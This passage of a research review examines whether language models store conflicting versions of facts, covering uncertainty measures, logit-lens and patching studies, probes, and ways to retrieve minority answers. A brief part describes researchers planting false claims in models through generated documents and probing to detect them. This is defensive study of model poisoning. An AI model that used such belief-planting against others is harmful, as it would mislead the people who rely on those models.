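The scores for AmbigQA\* are higher partly because one answer dominates in many of its questions. The scores fell as the entropy of the Wikipedia shares rose, and some measures ranked the errors backwards on the most evenly divided questions. If the corpus is evenly divided, a model that gives the answers equal probability represents it accurately.

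Model size had opposite effects on the two kinds of question. Between the Gemma 3 models with 1 billion and 27 billion parameters, the score rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA\*. Tomov and colleagues suggest that small models often don't know any of the answers, so a wide spread usually indicates ignorance. Larger models had lower entropy on average and came closer to the Wikipedia shares. Their remaining spread is more closely related to the variety of answers in the text, so it is less useful as a sign of error.

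The estimates of p also have problems. The researchers sampled 30 answers at each model's default decoding settings, which can make p sharper than the model's raw probabilities. Their printed formula weights every sampled answer by its probability. If the calculation keeps repeated answers, this counts the probability twice and sharpens the distribution further. They also assign 0.01 to any answer missing from the samples, and for a collapsed model this arbitrary value largely determines the size of the error. For these reasons, the rankings are more trustworthy than any exact distance from the corpus shares.

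A more basic limitation is that most of these answers don't contradict each other. Heat, fuel and oxygen are all parts of the fire triangle, so a user wouldn't notice a mistake if a model always said "oxygen". The answers in AmbigQA often belong to different readings of the question. The experiment shows how models handle variety in their training text, but they may handle contradictory answers, such as two incompatible heights, differently.

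Tomov and colleagues also trained probes on the models' activations to predict epistemic uncertainty, or how far the model was from the Wikipedia shares. For the base models, these probes scored between 0.56 and 0.65 on the two datasets. The probes were not trained to detect disagreement in the training text, so their poor scores don't show that the network has no record of it.

### Do output probabilities follow corpus counts?

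The choice of p* assumes that a model's probabilities are related to how often the text states each answer. Tomov and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues (2025), who found that output probabilities correlate with counts in the training corpus, particularly for factual questions. Their own results fit this finding, since the models' probabilities were closer to the Wikipedia shares on questions whose answers Wikipedia mentions more often.

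A correlation does not show that a model's probabilities match the frequencies, however. Suppose the majority version has a share of 55%, 70% and 90% for three different facts. A model that squares every probability and rescales would give those versions 60%, 84% and 99%. Its probabilities rise with the shares, but it has sharpened all three. The correlation therefore makes it unlikely that models ignore how common each version is, but to measure how strongly they sharpen, researchers would have to compare the shares and the probabilities fact by fact, with better estimates of both.

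### When several answers are acceptable

The near-chance results depend partly on what counts as an error. Tomov and colleagues penalize a model for naming Elsa too often, even though a user would accept either princess. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) uses the more practical standard of whether the answer is acceptable.

The study has 539 sets of three matched questions. In each set, one version has a single right answer, one accepts any of several answers ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War") and one leaves out too much to be answered without clarification. Five models answered the questions, and the researchers compared 16 measures of uncertainty. They scored each measure by how well discarding the answers it rated most uncertain would remove the wrong ones, with 0 for random discarding and 1 for perfect discarding.

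On average, semantic entropy scored 0.59 on questions with one answer and 0.43 on questions with several. All 16 measures did worse on average on questions with several answers, though some did slightly better for two of the models. A limited test with the newer reasoning models GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 found the same decline. The spread of answers is still a useful signal of wrong answers when several answers are acceptable, but it is weaker than when only one is.

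If a question has four equally good answers and a model has learned all of them, each gets a probability of 0.25. A measure based on the probability of the given answer then assigns it 1.39 nats of uncertainty, the same as if only one of the four were correct and the model had not learned which.

Unclear questions had the opposite effect. The models almost never asked for clarification. They settled on one interpretation and answered consistently, so their measured uncertainty was lower than for ordinary wrong answers. A wide spread of answers therefore doesn't necessarily mean that something is wrong, and a question with no definite answer can still produce a narrow spread.

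Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, propose measuring the spread of possible readings of a question instead of the spread of answers. This detected ambiguous questions slightly better, with a score of 0.63 against 0.61. It wouldn't help with the Mount Bartle Frere question, which has only one reading, so the disagreement is entirely in the answers.

Asking for every answer at once may work better. Yang and colleagues, who wrote the original MAQA questions, prompted models to list all the valid answers and found that entropy and consistency between samples still estimated the models' uncertainty well. A model that has learned the three components of the fire triangle can give the same complete list each time, so variation between lists is more likely to come from missing knowledge. For a disputed height, the equivalent question would be which figures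 have been published.

### Questions with conflicting evidence

Few of these tests use answers that exclude each other. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) includes a small set that does, made up of yes-or-no questions from fact-checking sources. For some of them, such as "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?", the evidence points both ways.

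Semantic entropy from Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.50 at telling the contested questions from the others, where 0.5 is chance. The number of different meanings among the sampled answers scored 0.59, and a classifier trained on the activations of a middle layer scored 0.60. Taken at face value, these scores mean that the model was no more divided on contested questions than on settled ones, though its internal state contained a faint sign of the difference.

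The set is too small to support that conclusion. The scores come from 100 validation questions. Staliūnaitė and colleagues report accuracy figures which imply that only 18 of the 100 questions in the separate test set were uncontested. If the validation set has a similar split, chance would typically move a score up or down by about 0.08, so neither 0.59 nor 0.60 is clearly better than guessing. For the same reason, a score of 0.50 doesn't rule out a modest link between semantic entropy and real disagreement.

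## Traces of competing versions inside the network

The spread of a model's answers doesn't show whether it comes from disagreement in the training text or from missing knowledge. The network's activations contain more information than its final probabilities, so researchers have looked there for traces of stored contradictions.

Suppose a model has trained on text about three mountains. Every document about the first gives the same height, some documents about the second give height A while others give height B, and no document gives the height of the third. An internal signature of disagreement would be a pattern of activations that occurs for the second mountain but not for the other two. A pattern shared by the second and third would indicate only uncertainty. The signature should also occur for a disputed birthplace or employer, because a pattern found only for the second mountain might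 just record its two heights.

Such a search could find competition, in which parts of the network raise the probability of both A and B. It could also find a representation of the dispute, which is additional information that marks the height as contested and is much the same for every disputed fact. A network could have competition without this representation, which would be the more natural basis for an answer such as "sources disagree".

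### Reading a network partway through

The models in these studies are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. At each token's position, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. The components of each layer read from this stream and add updates to it (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026, *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*). Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward networks, usually called MLPs, transform the numbers at a single position. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores become the output probabilities.

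The logit lens applies that final conversion early, for example by computing token probabilities from the residual stream after layer 20 as if the network ended there. *PatchLens* (2026) cautions that this shows what information is present at a layer but not whether the model uses it, and that later layers may overwrite it.

Activation patching tests what causes a model's answer. Researchers save one component's activations while the model processes one prompt, then insert them while it processes another. If the answer changes, the inserted activations contained something that affects the answer.

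Probes, the small classifiers mentioned earlier, instead test for a particular property, such as whether a statement is true. A probe can detect that property using information that doesn't affect the model's answer.

### Two universities for one person

Pham and colleagues used the first two methods to study contradictions they planted themselves. They invented 2,000 people and wrote a short biography of each in the style of Wikipedia. For 1,000 of them, they added a second biography with a different university or employer. Niels Cavalli, for instance, attended the University of Ukopnwm in one text and the University of Ohfgrgr in the other. The names were nonsense so that the models would have no earlier knowledge of them. Each name began with a different token, so the probability of that token could stand for the probability of the whole version.

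The researchers trained four models on all 3,000 biographies, going through them 20 or 40 times. They trained a matched copy of each model on the 2,000 original biographies only. Then they gave the models the start of a biography, up to the disputed name, in five different wordings. Pham and colleagues report these average probabilities for the 1,000 people with two biographies:

| Model | Original version | Added version | Original version in the matched copy |
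|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| OPT-2.7B | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.60 |

The two versions received nearly equal probability on average, as frequency matching predicts for a 1:1 split, although 15% to 31% went to other tokens. Individual prompts were less balanced. In GPT-2 XL, the gap between the two versions on a single prompt averaged 0.27, with about 0.56 for the leading version and 0.29 for the other, a ratio of about two to one. With two further wordings, the average gap was about 0.36. The model therefore matched the training frequencies only on average across many people.

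The most probable version often depended on the wording. For 49% of the people in GPT-2 XL, and 65% to 69% in the other models, each version was the most probable answer to at least one of the five wordings. The facts about these people are intra-memory conflicts even under Xu and colleagues' definition, which requires different responses to similar inputs. For the remaining people, at least one version was never the most probable answer. Still, across all the runs, each version fell outside the five most probable tokens only 4% to 7% of the time.

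### Where the two copies diverge

Pham and colleagues applied the logit lens at successive layers and measured the entropy of the probabilities. Entropy in the two copies of GPT-2 XL diverged only at layer 40 of 48. After that, it kept falling towards zero in the matched copy but rose towards 1 in the copy trained on contradictions. An even split between two answers has an entropy of 1 bit. The other three models showed a similar pattern, with the copies again diverging in the last few layers.

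The researchers conclude that a model forms a firm prediction early and processes the conflicting information only near the end. The curves are good evidence of competition in the late layers, because the matched copy rules out the possibility that these prompts are simply hard. They are weaker evidence that the competition starts there. Low entropy in the middle layers means that the provisional prediction is concentrated on a few tokens, but we can't tell from entropy which tokens they are, so the model may not have settled on either university.

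The logit lens could also make the conflict seem to arise later than it really does, because it often fails to decode early layers (*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, 2025). In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), the logit lens revealed the computation behind one kind of completion only in layers 9 to 11. A tuned lens, which learns a separate correction for each layer, revealed it six layers earlier. But a tuned lens might make the conflict seem to arise too early, because its corrections are fitted to the model's final output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that this fitting can hide the intermediate steps.

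The conflict may also begin earlier in the text. The entropy curves describe only the last token before the answer, and the person's name comes much earlier. If the network retrieves both universities at the name and attention heads copy them forward in late layers, the last position will show no conflict before those layers.

The comparison is also least reliable for GPT-2 XL. Half of the people had identical biographies in both training sets, so the two copies of each model should have made the same predictions about them. The GPT-2 XL copies had the same most probable token for only 86% of these people, compared with 100% for the other three models.

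More seriously, the experiment compares disputed facts with settled ones but not with unknown ones. Pham and colleagues used a pool of 25 invented universities, so a model that guessed evenly among them would have an entropy of 4.6 bits, which is easy to distinguish from 1 bit. But rising entropy has the same weakness as semantic entropy when a fact is only half learned. A model that gives one university 89% and spreads the rest evenly over the other 24 also has an entropy of 1 bit.

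Late settling doesn't reliably indicate ignorance either. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) found that different models tended to settle on wrong answers later in the network than on correct ones, but 80% of the correlations were below 0.3.

### Steering towards the other version

To find out which components affect the choice, Pham and colleagues took the cases in which a model gave the added version and tried to make it give the original one. They used several methods, including these two:

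- **Amplification.** They ran the model once, saved the activations of the attention heads that most favoured the original version, and ran it again with those activations multiplied by five.
- **Patching from the copy.** They found the heads that most favoured the added version and replaced their activations with those from the matched copy, which had learned only the original version.

Each method changed 30 heads, chosen separately for each case. They also tried real facts, using passages from DynamicQA. These contradictions were planted too, by training the models on 2,000 passages of which 1,000 were contradictory, but the subjects were real and the original training text may already have mentioned them. The table gives the percentage of answers that switched:

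| Model | Amplification, invented people | Amplification, real facts | Patching, invented people | Patching, real facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 96.0% | 77.7% | 68.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 91.5% | 57.3% | 80.5% | 52.6% |
| OPT-2.7B | 99.4% | 68.4% | 97.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 83.9% | 48.3% | 92.1% | 35.4% |

Patching all the heads in the single best layer, which has about as many heads as the selected set, switched only 21% to 67% of answers about invented people and 14% to 43% of those about real facts. Patching randomly picked heads worked less well than patching the selected ones. So the choice of answer depends on particular heads in several layers, not just on how many are patched.

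Amplification is better evidence that the model had stored the version it didn't give, because it uses only the model's own activations. Patching brings in activations from a model that had learned only the original university, so it might produce that answer even in a model that had never stored it. Steering the model towards a third university that neither biography mentions would test this. If that worked as often, the high success rates would be weak evidence of stored contradictions. The same test would be useful for amplification, since multiplying by five could turn a weak guess into the top answer.

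Steering worked less well on real facts in every model. Pham and colleagues attribute this to the original training text, where the competing answers appear an unknown number of times and in many contexts. Results from invented people may therefore not carry over to ordinary disagreement. The two versions of an invented person's details appear equally often, in near-identical biographies added during a short final stage of training, whereas a real 70/30 split builds up throughout training, across documents that differ in many other ways.

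### Separate circuits or shared ones?

Pham and colleagues suggest that separate circuits (groups of components that work together) retrieve the two versions, and that the stronger signal determines the answer. When they removed heads that strongly favoured both versions and amplified only those specific to one, the success rate for invented people rose to between 97% and 99.8%.

Pham and colleagues also looked for a general circuit that handles conflicts regardless of the fact involved. They selected the attention heads that ranked among the 30 strongest for at least half of the 1,000 people, which gave 5 heads in GPT-2 XL and 14 to 27 in the other models. Patching these heads switched 5% of answers about invented people in GPT-2 XL and 33% to 52% in the others. On real facts, it switched 3% to 29% of answers. They consider these effects modest and conclude that a universal circuit is unlikely,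 though they acknowledge that a better search might find one.

The circuits overlap heavily, however. In the experiment with invented people, an average of only 7 to 14 heads per person remained after the researchers removed those that supported both versions, so most of the strongest heads were shared. The shared heads might retrieve any university connected with the person, while a few others determine which one the model gives. In Llama-3.2-1B, using the same 27 heads for everyone switched 47% of answers, more than half the success rate of 30 heads chosen separately for each person.

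The search was also unsuited to finding a representation of the dispute, because it ranked heads by how much they raised the probability of one version or the other. A head that detected disagreement might instead lower the model's confidence in general, or make words such as "reportedly" more probable, and the search would have missed it. The negative result therefore concerns a shared mechanism for choosing between versions, and leaves open whether the network marks a fact as contested.

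Individual heads may not have stable roles either. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier work on conflicts between a model's stored knowledge and its prompt, in which heads that favoured one source switched to the other when the degree of conflict changed slightly. Pham and colleagues planted every contradiction at a 1:1 ratio, so the heads they identified might behave differently at 70:30.

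Finally, they intervened only on attention heads, because the logit lens attributed larger changes in probability to attention than to MLPs. Earlier research, however, had linked MLPs to the recall of facts. If MLPs supply the competing versions and attention heads mainly move information, steering the heads could control the answer without revealing where the contradiction is stored.

### Several answers without a dispute

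In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) found that MLPs had the larger role when models answered list questions. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct to name three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. They kept the cases where all three answers were correct and applied the final conversion separately to what the attention heads and MLPs added at each layer.

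In the middle layers, attention mainly copied the subject of the question, such as the country, to the last position. From the middle to the later layers, the MLPs raised the scores of all three answers, including any the model had already given. Starting at layer 28 of 32, attention lowered the scores of the answers already given, and the MLPs strengthened this effect. Yan and Jia call this sequence promote-then-suppress.

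They tested the causes by adding noise to parts of the prompt and restoring the original activations one component at a time. The most effective restorations raised the probability of the correct next answer by around 0.55, whether the noise affected the subject or the earlier answers. With a noisy subject, MLPs mattered most in early layers at the subject and in late layers at the last position, while attention mattered most in middle layers at the last position. This supports the suspicion that reading only the last position can miss the start of a conflict.

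The comparison also shows that finding several answers active together in a network is not enough to identify disagreement, because some questions have several correct answers. If a researcher found that the network promotes two heights for a mountain, that would establish competition between them, but the same measurement on a question asking for a French city would look much the same. A convincing signature of disagreement therefore has to be absent for questions with several correct answers, as well as for settled and unknown facts.

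It isn't clear how far promote-then-suppress applies to disputed facts. On a list question, the model suppresses answers it has already written. When a user asks once for the height of the mountain, there is no earlier answer to suppress, so some other process has to select between A and B. Yan and Jia also excluded every case with a wrong answer, which left only 10% to 15% of the questions about artists and actors. The remaining questions covered facts the models had learned well, and the models might promote a minority version much less strongly.

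### What a disagreement between probe and output means

When training text is split between answers A and B, a model may always answer A even though a probe finds signs of uncertainty inside it. One explanation is that training removed B from the model's output but left a trace of it in the network. Studies of true and false statements offer simpler explanations.

In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) compared the output probabilities of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with the predictions of probes trained on the models' last layers. On one set of factual claims, GPT-J's outputs were right 50% of the time and the probe was right 71% of the time. On a set of yes-or-no search questions, the difference was less than one percentage point. The probes did better mostly because they were better calibrated. Only one of the three question sets had many cases in which the output was confidently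 wrong and the probe confidently right.

More often, either the probe or the output was confident and the other was unsure. We would expect this pattern for a disputed fact whose majority version dominates the output, but overconfidence about an unknown fact produces it too. Liu and colleagues didn't sort their questions by whether the training text disagreed. The probes, unlike the original models, had also been trained on labelled examples. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on correct answers, its outputs outperformed the probe on two of the three sets.

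The output probabilities may contain the trace too. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested a model with 0.6 billion parameters on whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered yes every time. A probe ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance. The gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" ranked them nearly as well, at 0.89. "Yes" always scored higher, but usually by less when the conclusion was invalid. Requiring a larger gap before counting an answer as yes raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe had almost no advantage over the scores.

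A model that always answers with the majority height could likewise give B a small probability, but one higher than any alternative gets when the height is undisputed. Researchers who find a trace of disagreement in the activations should therefore check whether it already appears in the output probabilities.

Probe studies also need to check whether simple features of the question could explain a probe's results. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares each probe with a classifier that has only features of the prompt, such as its topic, length and any year it mentions. Without such a comparison, researchers might not notice that a probe trained on Wikipedia's list of controversial articles had learned only that questions about borders and religions tend to be contentious. Such a probe could label a question as disputed even if the model's training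 text contained no conflicting answers to it.

### Probes that come close to detecting disputes

Fierro and colleagues' probes for changeable facts passed a similar check by outperforming a classifier given only the question templates. The probes also distinguished changeable facts from facts with several permanent answers, so the number of possible answers doesn't explain their success. The popularity of the subjects doesn't explain it either. Fierro and colleagues report that, in one group of similarly well-known subjects, the probes were about 85% to 95% accurate at separating changeable facts from those with one permanent answer. A rule based on popularity alone would have scored 46%.

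But each label applied to a whole type of fact, so all facts about which team a footballer plays for counted as changeable, even for players who had only one club. The probes could therefore succeed by detecting types of fact that tend to change, even if the network held no trace of two teams for a particular player.

Contested opinions leave a different kind of trace. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) asked models 220 questions that have no correct answer. One model adapted its advice almost perfectly to the user's political leaning, yet a probe on its middle layers predicted with 88% accuracy which side the model itself would take, against a baseline of 53%. The probe identified the side the model favoured, not whether the question was contested. A similar result for the mountain would be a trace of A in a model that answers B, with nothing to indicate a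 dispute.

The older version of a claim may be hard to find in the network when the newer one is much more recent and far more frequent in the training text. Slocum and colleagues applied truth probes to the models they had trained on false documents, described earlier. For most of the claims, the probes classified the new false version as true and the original version as false. If the models had recorded a dispute, the probes might have rated both versions as partly true.

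In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false and 20 true claims in one model and trained probes specifically to separate true claims from false ones, including the planted ones. The probes identified most of the false claims. But they failed on three of the five that were plausible and contradicted only what the model had previously learned about recent events, so in those cases the contradiction left no trace that a simple probe of this kind could use. The successful detections aren't clear evidence of a trace either, because the generated documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the researchers suspect the probe relied partly on this difference.

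A network may not represent uncertainty in a single place. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) found several separate directions in the activations that predict whether an answer will be correct. One of them could conceivably reflect conflicting training text, but labels that record only whether answers are right or wrong can't show which one, if any, does. The probes that Tomov and colleagues trained to predict error have the same limitation.

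### True, false and neither

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, trained probes to classify statements as true, false or neither, using 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The "neither" category covers unknown facts, using statements about things that don't exist, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." It contains no statements about which the training text disagrees, so the study doesn't show whether the probes would classify a disputed height as true, false or neither.

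The study mainly aimed to measure how well a belief holds up alongside a model's other beliefs. A statement counts as a belief if a probe's most likely label for it is "true". The researchers pair each belief with every statement that the probe doesn't label false, and use another probe to estimate whether the belief would still hold if the second statement were true. Graded belief stability is the fraction of these pairs in which the belief still holds.

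This is close to the idea of a stored conflict. Dies and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns "Oslo is in Norway" the same probability as "Paris is in France" but hasn't ruled out "Oslo is in Sweden", which makes the claim about Norway more fragile. A model that has learned both A and B for the mountain would be in the same position.

However, such a conflict would barely affect the measure, because every paired statement has equal weight. If only one of 1,000 statements gives the rival height, it can lower the stability of A by at most 0.001. A belief is therefore unstable when many statements disturb it, most of them unrelated to any specific rival.

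Stability partly predicted how much the models' beliefs shifted when their answers were challenged. Dies and colleagues compared beliefs to which the probe gave similar probabilities, and challenged the models' answers three times. Less stable beliefs shifted more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject area, though the difference was clearly above zero in only 11. Stability therefore provides some information beyond the probability of a single statement, but the study didn't test whether beliefs are less stable where documents disagree.

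No published study seems to have trained a probe to distinguish disputed facts from unknown ones. The small test by Staliūnaitė and colleagues came close, but its result could be due to chance and it had no separate group of unknown facts.

The experiment would modestly extend Pham and colleagues' design. Besides people with one university and people for whom the text gives two conflicting universities, the training text could include people who attended two in succession and people whose university it never mentions. Researchers could train a probe on these four groups, then test it on the same four cases for employers. The probe would have to outperform both the output probabilities and a classifier given only the prompt. All the people would need to appear equally often, so that the probe couldn't succeed by detecting how familiar a name is.

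## Whether the minority version can still be retrieved

A model that always gives the majority figure for a mountain's height may never have learned the minority figure. It may also have learned both but rank the majority figure higher in every ordinary context, or it may have learned the minority figure early in training and lost it later. The model gives the same answers in all three cases, but a better question can bring out the minority figure only if the model still stores it.

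Telling them apart takes a third height, C, that is as plausible as B but appears in no training document. If some way of questioning the model brings out B more readily than C, the model has stored something about B. Researchers who kept a copy of the model from earlier in training can make the same comparison there:

| What happened to B | Earlier copy | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| Never learned | No better than C | No better than C |
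| Learned but outcompeted | Usually better than C | Better than C |
| Learned, then overwritten | Better than C | No better than C |

Even if one method retrieves B no better than C, a stronger method might still find B. A further check is to train one copy of the final model briefly on B and another on C. If the first copy learns B faster than the second learns C, some trace of B probably survived.

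### Sampling and rewording

The simplest method is to ask the same question many times. Even a model that splits 99/1 would almost certainly give B at least once in a thousand answers at temperature 1, but it would probably also give heights that nobody wrote. The appearance of B therefore means little unless B turns up more often than C.

Sampling can also miss answers that a model has stored. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 answers per question from three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using about 1,700 questions on facts such as a book's author or a person's spouse. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. A stronger method, described below, suggests that the models had stored some of the right answers.

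Rewording the question can help where more samples don't, because a version that is very improbable after one wording may be likely after another. In Pham and colleagues' experiment, rewording often changed which version came first, but those versions were equally common, so we don't know whether it would also retrieve a version with a 10% share. Gekhman and colleagues used one wording per question, so other wordings might have produced some of the missing answers.

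### Naming a year

Adding a date to the question is a stronger cue, and it doesn't contain the answer. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) used Wikipedia tables to write 20,148 questions whose correct answer changes over time. Every question had five or more answers over the years from 2000 to 2023. They tested Meta's base model LLaMA-2-70B, whose training text ran to September 2022. When the questions had no date, the model's answers best matched the correct ones for 2019.

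They then added "as of year 2022, the answer is" to each question, along with five example questions answered as of that year, and did the same for 2021. The scores below, from 0 to 100, measure how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct answer. The last column shows each answer's best score against the correct answers for every year.

| Year in the prompt | Match with 2021 answers | Match with 2022 answers | Best match with any year |
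|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| 2021 | 25.9 | 19.7 | 56.7 |
| 2022 | 23.9 | 27.4 | 54.1 |

Each prompt helped most with the year it named, while the best match with any year barely changed. We would expect this if the prompt selected among versions the model had already stored. The scores in the last column are somewhat inflated, because the test questions had about 17 different answers on average, which makes accidental matches more likely.

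The model had also retained much older answers, although it favored others. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned it on answers that were correct in 2010, without mentioning the year, and its score on 2010 answers to other questions rose to as much as 2.8 times the original. The test questions came from different Wikipedia pages, so the model is unlikely to have learned the answers during fine-tuning.

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, looked for outcompeted answers one fact at a time. They took 8,746 cases from Wikidata in which a post, such as head of state, chief executive or head coach, passed from one person to another. For each case, they compared the probabilities that four base models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters gave to the old and new holders' names, averaged over the tokens of each name.

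Hossain and colleagues kept only the handovers where the new holder's name had an average probability of at least 5% per token when the question included a date from that person's term. Depending on the model, 28% to 66% of handovers met this threshold. In 4% to 10% of those, the old holder's name was more probable without the date and the new holder's name was more probable with it.

The researchers selected these conflict cases because a date had already reversed the ranking. Putting a differently worded date in front of the question recovered the new name in 61% to 81% of them, which mostly shows that two ways of giving a date tend to have the same effect. An instruction to answer with the most up-to-date fact recovered the new name in only 15% to 42%.

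Some of the old names had only a narrow lead over the new ones. Pushing the network's activations in a random direction was enough to put the new name ahead in 18% to 31% of cases. Pushing them in the direction associated with adding a date did so in 29% to 62% of cases, so the date does more than disturb the model.

The 5% requirement is also weaker evidence of knowledge than it seems, because the later tokens of a name are often easy to predict. Suppose a name has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.1%, 90% and 90%. Their geometric mean is about 9%, so the name passes, although the model would almost never start writing it. When the models wrote freely, no method consistently got them to produce the new name.

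Comparing two names also can't show whether the date favours the new holder in particular. Adding someone who never held the post, such as a defeated candidate, would help to test this. If the date raised the probability of that name just as much, the model might only be associating the year with people who were in the news.

It is also hard to tell in advance which questions need a date. Hossain and colleagues trained a probe to identify the conflict cases from the undated question alone, and it scored between 0.47 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance.

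### Changing the source or the language

Cueing a source has been tested less thoroughly. In the earlier experiment with newspaper and novel styles, the model still favoured the newspapers' version when test sentences were written like a novel, so the stylistic cue wasn't enough to retrieve the novels' version.

Language may be a stronger cue, because people who write in different languages often take different sides. In *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023) asked models, in English and in the claimants' languages, which claimant each of 251 disputed territories belonged to. For territories with a clear controlling country, OpenAI's GPT-4 named that country 76.9% of the time in the country's own language and 63.2% in the other claimants' languages. Asked about Crimea, it answered "Russia" in Russian and "Ukraine" in Ukrainian. The 7.1-billion-parameter base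 model BLOOM had a much larger gap, 71.6% against 36.9%.

Every question listed the claimants as options, so a model could choose the country that goes with the language without having stored any claim. The results therefore don't show that these models had learned both claims and that the language selected one. For BLOOM, the researchers compared the probabilities of the countries' names, and "España" may simply be more likely than "Marruecos" in a Spanish sentence. A better test would include territories that Spain has never claimed, with Spain among the options.

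The models' answers also change when the prompt suggests who is speaking. When the instructions made GPT-4 begin its answer "As a citizen of" the claimant country, the gap between languages grew from about 14 points to 20. Beginning with "As a UN peacekeeper" instead reduced the gap to 7.

Later work rules out one simple explanation, that models agree with whatever a question proposes. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on claims about tensions between the United States and China, and on the reverse of each claim, in both English and Mandarin. A model that agrees with everything gets a neutral score on this test, but all 11 models still leaned further towards China's side in Mandarin than in English. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern across three models without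 assigning them a nationality.

But the difference between languages isn't always in the direction the training text would suggest. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan and scored whether their answers acknowledged its self-government. DeepSeek Chat, a Chinese model, passed five in Chinese but only one in English. The test was very small, and Ko, a Taiwanese legislator, did most of the scoring. Still, post-training or filters can also make answers differ by language, and a difference produced that way is weak evidence of which versions the base model stored.

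### Asking whether a version is correct

A more direct method is to ask the model whether B is right. Models can often recognize a fact that they can't produce, a difference researchers call the generation-verification gap. Davidson and colleagues measured it for the invented facts described earlier, such as the claim that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. All eight models learned to judge an answer before they learned to give it.

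After the models had learned the facts, the researchers trained them further on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models' ability to give the answers collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined slowly and levelled off at a much higher level. That level was higher in larger models and in those trained longer on the original facts. A version that seems overwritten when a model has to produce it may therefore still be stored.

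The gap also exists in much larger commercial models. Davidson and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, and it was right half the time. When they showed it scores instead, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones.

### When a model agrees because it was asked

The weakness of this method is that the question contains the answer. A model might accept B because people who ask "Is it B?" are often right, or because B is a believable height for a mountain.

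Davidson and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by asking both whether an answer was correct and whether it was incorrect, so that a bias toward answering yes would cancel out. This doesn't remove the effect of plausibility, because a model that treats B as plausible will say yes when asked if B is correct and no when asked if it is incorrect.

C is the control for plausibility. If a model accepts B 60% of the time and C 55% of the time, having read B accounts for little of its agreement with B. C should also be about as close to A as B is, since a model may accept any figure near A. Researchers who invent the facts can generate the three heights together and assign them to A, B and C at random, but with real facts it is hard to be sure that nobody ever published C.

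The experiment in which models accepted both the old and the new answer after an update lacks this control. The researchers checked that the models hadn't linked the invented drugs to every disease by asking about real diseases, for example whether Hoibalbali cures malaria. But a model that accepted any invented drug as a cure for Blue Striped Axzazari would have passed this check. To show that the old answer had survived, the researchers would need to show that the models reject a third invented drug that never appeared in training.

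The tests on commercial models included something much closer to C. They covered stock market closing values, basketball scores and lottery numbers, and the researchers made false versions by slightly altering the real figures. The table gives acceptance rates averaged across the three subjects.

| Model and reasoning effort | Accepted true figures | Accepted altered figures |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 82% | 17% |
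| GPT-5.4, low | 82% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 90% | 39% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, medium | 91% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, medium | 69% | 83% |

GPT-5.4 mini accepted more true figures than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it also accepted most of the false ones, so its agreement is much weaker evidence that it had learned a figure. GPT-5.4 nano accepted false figures more often than true ones, so its agreement provides no such evidence.

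These figures test true facts against unpublished errors. A separate test comes closer to setting a fact against a competing answer that the model has also stored. Davidson and colleagues asked models whether a song had held a certain position on the Billboard Hot 100, the weekly American song chart, in a certain week. Some of the wrong songs had held that position one, three or five weeks earlier or later, and others were random picks from the top ten. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models rejected the songs from neighbouring weeks less often than the random ones. The difference was largest for songs one week away and shrank towards five weeks.

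That suggests answers from nearby dates compete with the right one, but it isn't conclusive. Songs usually move only a few places in a week, so a model that had stored only roughly when a song was popular and how high it climbed would make the same mistakes, even if it had not stored two competing charts.

### Ranking candidates from the inside

The strongest method scores a long list of candidate answers using the network's activations. Gekhman and colleagues added the correct answer to the 1,000 sampled answers for each question if it was missing. They used a probe, trained on other questions, to estimate from the activations whether each candidate was correct. For comparison, they ranked the candidates by output probability and by the model's probability of generating "True" when prompted to judge whether each one was correct.

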